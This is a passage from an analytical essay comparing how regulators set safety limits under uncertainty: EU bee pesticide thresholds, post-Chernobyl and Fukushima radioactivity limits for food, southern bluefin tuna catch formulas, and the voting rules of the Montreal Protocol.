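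Separating the goal from the measurement may have made agreement possible. In 2013 a government that disliked the 7% figure had to oppose the whole manual, including the tests on larvae, whereas in 2021 it could argue about the percentage and still support better tests. EFSA's *Bees and pesticides* now also stated openly that defining the goal was outside the agency's remit. EFSA advised on how much colonies vary, and politicians were responsible for deciding how much loss to allow.

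A competing interpretation is that ministers simply agreed to a weaker limit. A 10% limit lets more products pass and halves the size of the field trials. The vote of July 2019 supports this interpretation, because the committee reached a qualified majority for a reduced version of the guidance without help from ministers.

But if governments had only wanted weak rules, they could have kept the 2002 scheme by continuing to disagree, or used the natural-variation approach, which most of them had favoured, to justify a figure much higher than 10%. Some governments that would have refused 7% probably agreed because 10% was weaker. That is a less good explanation of why they agreed to tighten the existing rules at all, and the change of question seems to have helped with that. Putting 7% to the ministers as a separate question would have been a cleaner test. Because the number and the people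 who decided it changed together, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

### The 2023 guidance

EFSA published the revised guidance in May 2023, with goals "as agreed by risk managers" (EFSA, 2023). *Bees and pesticides*, by the testing company Eurofins, describes the calculation for honey bees. Assessors estimate the losses from contact with the pesticide, from a single meal, from repeated feeding and from harm to larvae. They combine these into one predicted reduction in colony size and compare it with the 10% limit.

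Bumble bees and solitary bees have no such number. EFSA reports that the evidence was not robust enough to set one and that most member states preferred an "undefined threshold" until better data arrive. Risk managers also decided to require further tests more often, partly to produce those data. Leaving the threshold undefined is more candid than applying a honey bee figure to other species with an added safety factor, but it is less protective for now because assessors have no limit to compare a product's effects against.

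The agreement on 10% did not bring the guidance into general use either. In *Regulation 1107/2009*, a presentation of 12 May 2026, Williams (2026) of the European Commission explained that the states first had to amend the uniform principles and the rules on which studies companies must submit. He expected a possible vote in June, after which the Council and Parliament would have three months to examine the amendments. Only then could the committee endorse the guidance, more than five years after the ministers' decision even on this timetable. PAN Europe (2026) complained that the vote, first planned for 2025, kept being postponed. In October, PAN Europe wrote in *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) that the committee's work on pesticides had been at a standstill for over a year, and that its late-September meeting had produced only a ban on one substance, buprofezin.

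The delay affects decisions about particular products. In 2022 EFSA could not exclude serious risks to wild bees from the insecticide flupyradifurone, but in July 2025 the EU extended its approval to June 2029. According to PAN Europe, the Commission acknowledged in March 2026 that a lack of suitable guidance had prevented an adequate evaluation of the substance's effects on bees other than honey bees. PAN Europe replied that the Commission could ask EFSA to review flupyradifurone with the 2023 guidance without waiting for the committee, as it had asked EFSA to review the neonicotinoids with an earlier method that the states had not endorsed.

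## Radioactive food after Chernobyl: emergency limits that expire

When a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had no common limit for radioactivity in food. Governments could argue about bees for a decade, by contrast, because the 2002 scheme stayed in force. Fallout from Chernobyl reached all twelve member states except Portugal, though it missed most of Spain. Most countries had their own emergency criteria, but these gave little help in choosing what to do, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*.

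### The first five weeks

Inspectors measure radioactivity in becquerels (Bq), the number of atoms that decay each second. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 1986* (1986) set non-binding limits of 500 Bq per kilogram for milk and 350 for fruit and vegetables. Both limits were to fall by about half on 16 May and again on 26 May. That timetable suited radioactive iodine, which loses half its radioactivity in eight days, but not caesium-137, which takes 30 years.

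On 12 May ministers banned certain food imports from the Soviet Union and six other eastern European countries until the end of the month, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. The ban did not cover East Germany, which had a special trade agreement with West Germany. The Conservative MP Teddy Taylor later complained that food from the rest of the Eastern bloc could enter by that route.

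Countries still set different limits for home-grown food. Britain chose 1,000 Bq/kg for sheepmeat in June. David Clark, Labour's spokesman in the Commons, said West Germany used 600 and Sweden, which was not yet a Community member, used 300. In July the British government still had not been officially told the emergency levels for milk elsewhere in the Community, according to Hansard (1986).

### A four-month limit

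On 30 May 1986, the ministers replaced the import ban with *Council Regulation (EEC) No 1707/86*. It limited caesium-134 and caesium-137 combined to 370 Bq/kg in milk and infant food and 600 Bq/kg in other food. These limits applied only to imports from outside the Community. A shop in Britain could therefore sell Welsh lamb at 900 Bq/kg even though customs officers had to stop Polish lamb at 700.

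The ministers conceded in the preamble that the subject was "still in need of more thorough scientific study". In 1987 Donald Thompson, a junior British agriculture minister, said that the regulation had no basis in scientific advice and was an attempt to reconcile measures that some governments had already taken alone, "often for presentational as much as for scientific reasons".

The limits were due to expire on 30 September 1986. That day, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3020/86* (1986) extended them to February 1987, on the grounds that the Commission should "shortly" finish work on levels with a scientific basis. The Commission had not finished by February, so the Council extended the limits again, to 31 October 1987.

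### From becquerels to a dose

The Commission had asked the Article 31 group for advice. This is a panel of radiation experts named after an article of Euratom, the Community's nuclear treaty. The experts recommended a limit of 5,000 Bq/kg of caesium for most foods. In June 1987 the Commission proposed limits for any future accident. It accepted the experts' figures for every other radioactive substance but divided the caesium figure by four, to 1,250 Bq/kg.

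To compare these numbers, we can convert them into a radiation dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv). Natural sources give the average person two or three mSv a year. The dose from food is

becquerels per kilogram × kilograms eaten in a year × dose per becquerel.

The standard dose factor for an adult who swallows caesium-137 is about 0.000013 mSv per becquerel. (For caesium-134 it is about half as much again.) Suppose that somebody eats 600 kg of food a year, a round number, and that 10% of it is exactly at the limit of 1,250 Bq/kg while the rest is clean. The dose is then

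1,250 × 60 × 0.000013 = 0.98 mSv a year.

| Limit for most food | Dose if 10% of food is at the limit | Dose if all food is at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 Bq/kg | 0.47 mSv | 4.7 mSv |
| 1,000 Bq/kg | 0.78 mSv | 7.8 mSv |
| 1,250 Bq/kg | 0.98 mSv | 9.8 mSv |
| 5,000 Bq/kg | 3.9 mSv | 39 mSv |

The share of contaminated food in people's diets matters more here than the choice between limits of 1,250 and 5,000 becquerels per kilogram. In a debate between British MPs, Richard Livsey, a Liberal, said that a limit of 5,000 could lead to as many as 29,000 cancers in the European Community. Peter Thurnham, a Conservative, replied that this assumed people ate nothing but highly contaminated food, but neither MP gave calculations to support his claim.

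### Why governments disagreed

Britain, France and Spain wanted a limit of 5,000, while West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted one much lower than 1,250, according to speakers in a Commons debate of October 1987 recorded in Hansard. One speaker also included Italy among the countries that wanted a stricter limit.

The British government's best argument was that the earlier caesium limits had been set low as a precaution, because in May 1986 nobody could be sure which other, more dangerous substances were in the food. The experts had since proposed separate limits for strontium, iodine and plutonium, which made the extra margin unnecessary. Ministers also wanted to avoid an overreaction, because traders would often have to destroy food above the limit.

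Opponents answered that the evidence increasingly pointed the other way. New data on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suggested that radiation was more dangerous than experts had thought, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose risk estimates the Community used, was reviewing its standards. MPs mentioned possible corrections by factors of two to fifteen. Their own government's scientists had expected the contamination from Chernobyl to clear in about 60 days, but upland sheep were still under restrictions about 540 days after the accident.

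Some of the arguments were about trade and trust. Britain exported about a fifth of its lamb, nearly all of it to the Community, and one Welsh MP said the lack of a common limit had given France an excuse to keep Welsh lamb out. Clark warned that shoppers might boycott lamb if the government raised the limit. Farmers who had lived with the limit of 1,000 for eighteen months would also wonder why they had gone through the hardship. Livsey suspected that France and Britain wanted looser limits because they relied on nuclear power or planned to. This was an opponent's guess, but it would fit the two countries' positions.

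British ministers called the Commission's division by four arbitrary, with some justification, since the Commission published no calculation that led to that number. But the experts' figure of 5,000 also rested partly on judgment. They had written that the level of safety was "a subjective judgment" and that the choice had to balance the risk against the costs of protection. A risk manager can therefore strike that balance differently without rejecting the experts' science.

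The voting rules help to explain the deadlock. The twelve states then had 76 votes in total, and a qualified majority needed 54, so 23 were enough to block a proposal. Britain, France and Spain had 28 votes. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had only 18, but with Italy they also had 28. Either camp could therefore block a proposal, but neither could easily replace the Commission's number with its own, because ministers had to be unanimous to amend a proposal without the Commission's consent.

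### The limits lapse

The import limits expired on 31 October 1987 with nothing to replace them. Ministers met on 8 November and again failed to agree. According to Hansard, every member except Greece promised to keep to the old limits in the meantime, for imports and for trade within the Community.

The expiry date did not lead to an agreement in time, but no chaos followed. The promise was weaker than a regulation, because Greece had not made it and any of the other eleven states could have dropped it.

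Hansard (1987) records that ministers reached a deal on 14 December, subject to Italy's formal approval. They accepted permanent rules for future accidents and agreed to bring back the Chernobyl import limits for three months, or for two years once the permanent rules had passed. This looks like a compromise, because the stricter states kept the limits of 370 and 600 for food affected by Chernobyl, while the others got a higher limit for future accidents. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3955/87* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) restored the import limits on 22 December. Ministers had first adopted the limits of 370 and 600 for four months, but these were among the European food limits that the campaign group foodwatch criticised after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

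### Limits agreed before the accident

The permanent rules, also adopted on 22 December, are in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 3954/87* (1987). An annex held the limits in reserve, and an accident started the following procedure:

1. The Commission receives official information that food has reached the annex levels or is likely to. If the circumstances require it, the Commission puts those levels into force immediately, without a vote.
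2. This first regulation lasts for three months at most.
3. Within one month, after consulting experts, the Commission proposes to the ministers that they confirm the limits or adapt them to the accident.
4. The ministers decide by qualified majority before the three months are over.
5. If they do not decide, the annex levels continue to apply until they do, or until the Commission withdraws its proposal because the danger has passed.

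The fifth step matters most when governments disagree. The 1986 import limits had lapsed when ministers could not agree. Under the new rules, the agreed levels stayed in force if ministers deadlocked, so the three-month period was in effect a deadline for the ministers. States content with the annex could wait, because those that wanted stricter or looser limits had to assemble a qualified majority.

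For caesium, the annex allowed 1,000 Bq/kg in dairy produce and 1,250 in most other food, which was the Commission's figure rather than the experts'. In the preamble, the ministers cited the latest scientific advice, but also "the need for reassuring the public" and a wish to stay in line with practice elsewhere.

The original rules left the values for baby food, liquids and animal feed blank. The Council of the European Communities amended the rules in July 1989 through *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 2218/89*. The completed caesium limits are 400 for baby food and 1,000 for liquids, according to *Consumption restrictions on contaminated foodstuffs*, a page by the French nuclear safety authority, ASNR.

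### Fukushima

The stored limits got their first big test after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan on 11 March 2011. Two weeks later, the Commission applied them to Japanese food and required checks on imports. It used its emergency powers under general food law, with the standing committee's support, so ministers did not have to confirm the measures.

The EU already had limits that governments had negotiated for eighteen months in the 1980s, but its limit of 1,250 Bq/kg for most food would have admitted food that was illegal in Japan, where the provisional limit was 500. In April 2011, after the EU's limits had applied for less than three weeks, the Commission lowered them for Japanese imports to Japan's levels, 500 for most food and 200 for milk and infant food. A year later Japan cut its general limit to 100, and the EU followed. The EU then narrowed the range of foods and regions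 that needed testing as the results improved, and lifted the last special restrictions in August 2023.

This was a sensible way to handle an accident abroad. Importers had a rule at once, and the EU then improved it by adopting Japan's stricter limits. After an accident inside the EU, there might be no stricter foreign limits to adopt, and imports might not easily replace the food that farmers had to throw away.

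foodwatch thought even the new limits far too loose. Together with IPPNW, an international physicians' group, it demanded 8 Bq/kg for milk and baby food and 16 for everything else, in line with German rules on discharges from nuclear plants. By the calculation above, an adult whose entire diet contained 16 Bq/kg would get about 0.12 mSv a year. foodwatch argued that enough cleaner food was available. That was a good argument about imports from Japan in 2011, but it would be a risky assumption for a limit meant to cover any accident.

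### The replacement of 2016

In 2010 the European Commission (2010) had still wanted ministers to keep the power to adjust limits after an accident. It dropped that plan after Fukushima and proposed a committee procedure instead, as EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2013)576* (2013) sets out. The result was the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (Euratom) 2016/52* (2016):

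| | Rules of 1987 | Rules of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Commission acts at once | The Commission acts at once if urgent, otherwise after a committee vote |
| Limits it can set | The stored values | The stored values or lower ones |
| Length of the first regulation | Three months at most | Three months at most |
| Who decides what follows | Ministers, by qualified majority | The Commission, with the standing committee |
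| If the states deadlock | The stored values continue | The Commission may decide after the Appeal Committee |
| National exceptions | None | Temporary, at a state's request and with evidence |

The standing committee follows the same examination procedure as for glyphosate. In an urgent case, however, it votes after the limits have taken effect, and the Commission must repeal them only if a qualified majority votes against them. The stored values no longer continue automatically, so the limits lapse if the states deadlock over the next regulation and the Commission adopts nothing.

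The Commission can now set lower limits, so it can match a stricter foreign limit within the procedure, which fixes the problem that Fukushima exposed. A state with a food shortage can ask for higher limits on particular foods eaten on its own territory.

The main caesium values stayed the same. The ministers said the values were still in line with the latest science and were based on a dose of 1 mSv a year and the assumption that 10% of food was contaminated, with different assumptions for infants. These assumptions do produce 1,250, as shown above, but the figure can hardly have come from them, since the Commission got it in 1987 by dividing 5,000 by four. In 1990 the ICRP raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer from radiation about fourfold, as the critics had predicted it might. Whether by luck or judgement, the Commission's cut had already allowed for a change of that size, whereas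 the experts' 5,000 would have had to be lowered.

Governments may not be as lucky with other stored limits. The stored values have no expiry date, unlike the limits put in force after an accident, which expire within three months unless somebody acts. The 1987 rules required the Commission to consult experts about the annex only "from time to time", and the 2016 rules set no date for renewing it.

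## Southern bluefin tuna: from unanimous deadlock to an agreed formula

The countries that catch southern bluefin tuna have agreed on a formula that uses new data about the fish to set a new catch limit every three years. The EU's stored radioactivity limits, by contrast, stay the same until somebody decides to change them. The fishing countries adopted their formula only after years in which they could not agree on any limit.

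A catch limit for a depleted stock is a safety limit. The stock should recover if boats stay below it, but catching more carries too high a risk that it won't. Nobody can count the tuna in the southern oceans, so scientists infer their number largely from what fishing boats catch, and two teams can reach quite different conclusions from the same logbooks.

### Three members, three vetoes

Australia, Japan and New Zealand at first managed this fishery through three-way talks. In 1993 they signed a treaty creating the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). The treaty text, published by CCSBT, gives each party one vote and requires "a unanimous vote of the Parties present" for decisions, so any member present could veto a proposal. The International Whaling Commission, by contrast, can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a state that objects is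 not bound.

The three countries had last agreed on limits in 1989: 6,065 tonnes a year for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand, or 11,750 tonnes in total. The catch in 1981 had been about 45,000 tonnes. The new commission also adopted the goal of restoring the parent stock (the fish old enough to breed) to its 1980 size by 2020. The members agreed on this goal, and none disputed that the stock was severely depleted, but they disagreed about whether it would recover at current catches.

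In September 1995 Japan asked to raise the total by 6,000 tonnes, or about half. Australia and New Zealand wanted no change. Each side could block any limit it opposed, as Serdy explains in *The Other Australia/Japan Dispute on Living Marine Resources*. Serdy was on Australia's legal team in the later litigation, so his judgements about Japan call for some caution, but the deadlock follows from the voting rule.

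For a while, a bargain outside the commission kept the members able to agree unanimously. Australia admitted Japanese boats to its waters and ports only while a negotiated limit covered their catch, so in 1996 and 1997 Japan dropped its demand just in time to keep that access. From 1998, access was no longer enough of an incentive, and the members did not agree on another limit until 2003.

### Fish in squares that nobody fished

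Fisheries scientists use the catch rate, such as the number of tuna caught per 1,000 hooks, as a sign of how many fish there are. They divide the ocean into squares of five degrees latitude by five degrees longitude and compare the rates over the years. In the early 1990s the Japanese fleet stopped fishing in many of the squares, and catch rates for young tuna rose in those it still fished. Whether the stock had grown depended on how many tuna were in the squares the fleet had left, and nobody had data from those.

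Suppose that ten years ago the boats fished 100 squares and caught 3 tuna per 1,000 hooks in each. Today they fish only 50 squares and catch 4 on average, with 2 in the poorest square. These numbers are invented. If scientists add up the catch rates for all 100 squares, they get an index of the stock that depends on what they assume about the 50 abandoned ones:

| Assumption about each abandoned square | Index ten years ago | Index today | Change |
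|---|---|---|---|
| As many tuna as the average fished square | 300 | 400 | +33% |
| As many as the poorest fished square | 300 | 300 | None |
| No tuna | 300 | 200 | −33% |

The commission's scientists called the most optimistic assumption "constant squares" and the most pessimistic one "variable squares". Constant squares makes sense if captains choose where to fish at random. Variable squares, which counts abandoned squares as empty, is meant for captains who know exactly where the fish are. But even they would leave a square with some tuna in it if other squares had more, so, as Serdy notes, zero is a lower bound and not a realistic estimate. Real captains know something, but not everything, about where the fish are, so the scientists also tried methods in between, such as estimating an abandoned square from its neighbours.

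Japan's scientists interpreted the catch rates optimistically, and those of Australia and New Zealand pessimistically. Besides the squares, they disagreed about whether the parent stock would recover. In 1989 every Japanese projection had shown it rising, while the Australian projections varied with whether the number of young fish joining the stock each year returned to its old average or stayed at its recent low. The Japanese scientists accused the Australians of deliberate pessimism, and the Australians replied that the Japanese recovery rested on optimistic assumptions about young fish. When the dispute later reached the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, Judge Laing wrote a separate opinion listing these and several other points on which eminent scientists held "diametrically opposed" opinions (ITLOS, 1999).

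### An experiment without agreed consequences

In 1994 an outside expert suggested fishing in areas that boats had abandoned, to find out how many tuna were there. The existing catch limit would be divided between those areas and the ones still being fished. Japan liked the idea but wanted the experimental catch on top of the limit, at one point asking for 6,000 tonnes a year for three years.

Australia and New Zealand were open to experiments under certain conditions, which all three countries agreed on in 1996: the programme had to be joint, it must not endanger the recovery, and they had to agree beforehand how its results would change the catch limit. *Experimental catches and the precautionary approach* (Polacheck, 2002) describes these conditions as broadly consistent with active adaptive management, which means managing a stock partly to learn about it.

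Japan's early proposals contained no rule for setting a catch limit from the experiment's results. Some later ones did, but the rule only allowed the limit to rise if the results were good. If they were bad, Japan offered at most to make up for the experimental catch by catching less later. According to Serdy, Australia and New Zealand objected that Japan had proposed no way to measure the damage and expected them to prove it. Damage to a slow-growing stock takes years to show, so there would always be a case for waiting another year before cutting the limit. Catching less later would not help if the stock collapsed in the meantime.

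They also doubted that the experiment justified the extra catch. They argued that even if it settled the question of the squares, it would only slightly narrow the differences over recovery, and that other research could reduce the uncertainty with little or no extra catch.

These were good objections, but the commission's members had never agreed on a rule for turning data into an ordinary catch limit either. Polacheck, who was on Australia's scientific team, says the talks failed partly because the commission had no such framework.

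In July and August 1998 Japan ran a pilot experiment without the others' consent. Its total catch that season was about 7,500 tonnes, 1,464 tonnes above its last agreed limit. Japan planned three further annual programmes and started the first in June 1999.

### Two tribunals

Australia and New Zealand took Japan to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in July 1999. Setting up an arbitral tribunal takes time, so they also asked ITLOS, a permanent court in Hamburg, for temporary orders. Japan replied that the dispute was scientific, not legal. If the court stepped in, Japan wanted it to order six months of negotiations and then send any remaining disagreements to a panel of independent scientists.

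In its order of 27 August 1999 in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, ITLOS held that the dispute also raised points of law. The judges said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" while the science was uncertain. By 18 votes to 4, they told each country to keep to its last agreed limit and to count the 1999 experimental catch against that limit. By 20 votes to 2, they allowed further experiments only if the other countries agreed or the catch fitted within the national limit.

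ITLOS thereby supplied the default outcome that the commission lacked. It could do this without knowing how many tuna were in the abandoned squares, because it used the previous catch limits. But those limits were ten years old, and neither side's scientists had shown that they were right.

The order lasted less than a year. In August 2000 the arbitral tribunal revoked the temporary measures after deciding that it had no jurisdiction, because the tuna treaty sends a dispute to a court only if every party to the dispute consents. Each of the three countries could therefore block a court case to which it was a party, as well as any decision in the commission.

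*The Other Australia/Japan Living Marine Resources Dispute*, the published version of Serdy's paper, recalls in its abstract that many observers assumed Australia and New Zealand would have lost anyway, because international courts were reluctant to go into scientific questions. Serdy thinks their case was stronger than that. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic. The judges declined to assess the scientific merit of the programme's aims and asked only whether its design, including the number of whales killed, was reasonable for achieving them. Arbitrators could have asked the same about the tuna experiment. But Australia and New Zealand had asked them to hold Japan to its old limit until the three countries agreed on another, so winning would have stopped the extra fishing without bringing them any closer to agreeing on how much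 fishing the stock could bear.

### What ended the deadlock

The members agreed on a limit again in 2003, when Japan gave up its demand for an increase. Serdy's explanation is mainly commercial. Heavy imports and a long recession had produced a glut of tuna in Japan, and prices had fallen sharply, so extra quota was worth less.

The commission had meanwhile given its scientific committee an independent chair and added a panel of outside scientists, who could help the national teams agree and could give governments their own view if the teams did not. This was close to what Japan had proposed in Hamburg, although the panel only advised. It is hard to tell how much these changes contributed to the 2003 deal, given the state of the market. They probably mattered more for the next task, agreeing on a formula.

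Fisheries scientists call such a formula a management procedure. It specifies in advance which data they will collect and how those data will change the limit. According to Butterworth, the approach began in the International Whaling Commission and had spread slowly from there.

The first attempt for southern bluefin failed. The scientific committee agreed on a procedure in 2005, and the commission adopted it in principle. It then emerged that fleets had substantially under-reported their catches for a long time, and confidence that the procedure would work collapsed, as Kolody and colleagues (2008) recount in *Salvaged pearls*. If the catches entered in a model are too low, its estimates of how the stock responds to fishing will be wrong. The index would also be wrong if the missing fish came from the fleets whose catch rates went into it. The scientists had spent the 1990s arguing about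 how to interpret data that may have been unreliable.

The discovery also makes it hard to say who was right. By 2010 the spawning stock was down to about 5% of its original size, so the recovery that Japan's scientists had projected had not happened. But they had assumed in their projections that fleets were catching only what they reported.

### Testing formulas on stocks that don't exist

The commission adopted its second attempt at a formula in 2011. Here is a simplified example of the steps, with all the numbers invented except the target and the caps on changes.

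The governments start with a target and a probability: the stock should have a 70% chance of reaching 20% of its original size by 2035. Scientists then build 1,000 simulated stocks in a computer. In some of them the abandoned squares are full of tuna and in others they are empty. Some have many young fish and some have few, and in some the fleets catch more than they report. The scientists apply each candidate formula to every simulated stock, year by year, and count how many reach the target:

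| Candidate formula | Stocks that reach the target | Average catch per year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit at 15,000 tonnes | 610 of 1,000 | 15,000 tonnes |
| Change the limit by the same percentage as the index | 700 of 1,000 | 17,000 tonnes |
| Follow every fall in the index, but only half of every rise | 850 of 1,000 | 14,000 tonnes |

A government that wants 70% picks the formula that follows the index. A more cautious government might want 85% and would have to accept 3,000 tonnes less fish a year. In practice the scientists can adjust, or "tune", a formula until it meets the agreed probability almost exactly.

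The members choose the formula that follows the index, with two extra rules: no change may exceed 3,000 tonnes, and they ignore changes of under 100 tonnes. From then on the data set the limit, starting at 15,000 tonnes:

| Three-year period | Change in the index | Limit before the extra rules | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +10% | 16,500 tonnes | 16,500 tonnes |
| Second | +30% | 21,450 tonnes | 19,500 tonnes (largest rise allowed) |
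| Third | −0.5% | 19,403 tonnes | 19,500 tonnes (change too small) |
| Fourth | −20% | 15,600 tonnes | 16,500 tonnes (largest cut allowed) |

The governments only need a formula that does well enough across the possible numbers of tuna in the abandoned squares, so they never have to decide which number is right. Their disagreement can even make a formula easier to accept, because before the data arrive, both sides can think they have the better deal. A country that expects the stock to grow expects the formula to raise its catch, while a country that expects a decline expects the formula to impose cuts that it could never have got through a unanimous vote.

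Choosing the simulated stocks still requires judgement. If 900 of the 1,000 have plenty of young fish, a risky formula will look safe. A country that can't win an argument about the catch limit might therefore try to influence which stocks are simulated, and few outsiders would notice.

### The formula in use

The 2011 formula, known as the Bali Procedure, had the same target as the example. It guided the limits from 2012 to 2020. Over that period, the spawning stock grew from about 5% to about 20% of its original size, according to CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*. The stock reached the target about fifteen years early.

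One of its data sources was an aerial survey of young tuna. When that survey ended, the members needed a new formula and adopted the Cape Town Procedure, which has set the recommended limits from 2021 on. It aims for a 50% chance of reaching 30% of the original stock by 2035, and it must also meet the old target.

The new procedure estimates the number of two-year-olds by gene tagging. Scientists take a tissue sample from young fish, release them and later look for the same DNA in the catch. If they tag 10,000 fish and later find 50 of them among 10,000 caught, there were about 2 million. They estimate the number of adults by counting close relatives among the fish they sample, because parents and offspring turn up together less often when the population is large. Neither method needs an assumption about squares where nobody fishes, but the procedure still uses catch rates too, so that problem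 is reduced rather than solved. The test models also now include plausible amounts of illegal and unreported fishing, according to CCSBT's page on catch limits.

These are the recent limits for all members together:

| Period | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 17,647 tonnes |
| 2021–2023 | 17,647 tonnes |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 tonnes |
| 2027–2029 | 23,647 tonnes |

Australian scientists presented the calculation for 2027–2029 to the scientific committee in 2025 (CCSBT, 2025). It produced a rise of 3,000 tonnes, the largest that the procedure allows. The treaty still requires a unanimous vote to adopt the number, and the members adopted it at their 2026 meeting. Japan's limit for 2024–2026 is 7,247 tonnes, still less than it caught in 1998, including the catch from its experiment.

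The 2026 assessment puts the stock at 28% of its original level, with a range of 21% to 37%, up from 23% in 2023. This measure weights each age group by its contribution to reproduction, so it differs slightly from the earlier one. CCSBT expects the stock to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years ahead of schedule. The stock has recovered while the catch limit has gone up, but this can't all be credited to the formula, since nobody knows what the members would have agreed without it.

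A formula can go wrong if something happens at sea that the simulations did not include. The scientists therefore check every year for "exceptional circumstances", which allow them to recommend a different limit. They found some in 2026 because the catch rate for 2025 was unusually high. In the 1990s a high catch rate would have started an argument about whether the stock was recovering. This time, according to CCSBT, the scientists decided that the risk to the stock was low because the trend was positive, and left their advice unchanged.

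The clause has not faced a hard test yet, because the limit has not fallen since 2018 and governments find it easy to follow a formula that lets them catch more. If the data required a cut of 3,000 tonnes, a member could argue that the circumstances were exceptional or vote against the new limit. The members will review the whole procedure in 2027, and they have asked the scientists whether cheaper data, for instance from smaller surveys, would be enough.

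In Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025), Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American think tank, calls the tuna formula the "gold standard". But the formula sets only the total catch, and the members now argue about how to divide it. Indonesia, which joined after the disputes of the 1990s, has a limit of 1,336 tonnes for 2024–2026, including a temporary allowance of 130 tonnes and 21 tonnes transferred from Japan. It also has to give up 91.3 tonnes a year to make up for an earlier overcatch. It failed to get a larger share in 2025. In 2026 the members agreed on the shares for 2027–2029, with 3,000 more tonnes to divide.

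## Ozone-depleting chemicals: adjustments that bind states that voted against them

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a large majority change its limits, and the change binds even the states that voted against it. Under the tuna treaty, by contrast, any member can veto a new catch limit, even one that the agreed formula has produced.

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Scientists warned in the early 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, might be destroying it. Governments signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) in Montreal on 16 September of that year. For each listed chemical, the treaty takes a country's production and consumption in a past year as the baseline and sets a schedule of falling percentages,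 usually ending at zero. (Consumption means production plus imports minus exports.)

### Amendments and adjustments

To add a chemical, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only states that ratify it. This takes time. The treaty had 186 parties in March 2004, but many of them had not accepted the later amendments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004):

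| Amendment | Main additions | Ratifications | Share of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | More CFCs and two solvents | 171 | 92% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Methyl bromide and two groups of CFC substitutes | 159 | 85% |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | 113 | 61% |
| Beijing, 1999 | Production limits for one group of substitutes, and one new chemical | 66 | 35% |

To tighten the schedule for a chemical that is already listed, the parties need only an adjustment. The current treaty text, published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, and the clause on entry into force, quoted in International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, set out this procedure:

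1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties "make every effort" to agree by consensus.
3. If that fails, they may vote "as a last resort". The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties voting, and it also needs a double majority: more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the developed ones.
4. The UN notifies all parties. The adjustment binds every one of them and normally takes effect six months later.

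The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in Copenhagen in November 1992. The adjustments took effect for all parties in September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The London Amendment, adopted in 1990, had 65 ratifications by July 1993.

An adjustment can only change a schedule that a state has already accepted. In March 2004, 27 parties had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, so they had no methyl bromide schedule to adjust. A government that ratifies therefore consents to limits on a chemical and, in effect, to whatever timetable the majority later chooses. It can still leave the treaty with a year's notice.

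### From consumption to two groups of states

Under the 1987 rule, a two-thirds vote could already change the numbers, but the states in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The original text, in EUR-Lex (1988), made it even harder to cancel a cut that the treaty already contained. Production and consumption would fall to 50% of their 1986 levels unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

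The London Amendment, in the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced the consumption test for adjustments with the double majority. An invented example shows the difference. The treaty has 60 parties, and all of them vote. The 35 developed countries account for 85% of consumption and the 25 developing countries for 15%.

| Supporters of an adjustment | Share of votes | Share of consumption | Rule of 1987 | Rule of 1990 |
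|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 developed and 5 developing countries | 67% | 88% | Adopted | Fails (5 of 25 developing) |
| 18 small developed and all 25 developing countries | 72% | 35% | Fails | Adopted |

The new rule lets thirteen developing countries block an adjustment on their own. Previously, they would have needed eight more states or an ally that used large amounts of the chemicals.

The amendment includes no explanation for the change. The most likely reason is that developing countries used little of these chemicals in 1990 but were expected to use much more, so the treaty could not protect the ozone layer for long without them. They had little reason to accept a binding procedure in which their votes had almost no weight. Weighting votes by consumption would also have caused a problem later, because once most states had stopped using a chemical, the few still using it would have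 accounted for most of the remaining consumption and could have vetoed the end of the phase-out.

### A vote held in reserve

The parties are not known to have voted on any adjustment. They adopted adjustments by consensus at meetings in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999, among others. Klaus Töpfer, then head of UNEP, described their decision-making as "marked by consensus", according to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004).

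The voting rule may still matter. Suppose 150 states want to bring a phase-out forward by five years and ten object. If each state had a veto, the ten could refuse. With a vote available they will probably lose, so they do better to consent in return for a concession, such as a two-year delay or an exemption for a use they care about. The minutes would look the same if everybody had agreed from the start, so the record can't show how much the rule contributed. But it does at least show that the parties could still reach consensus when they had the option of voting. Some Codex members feared that voting would prevent consensus when they argued against a vote on ractopamine.

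### The assessment panels

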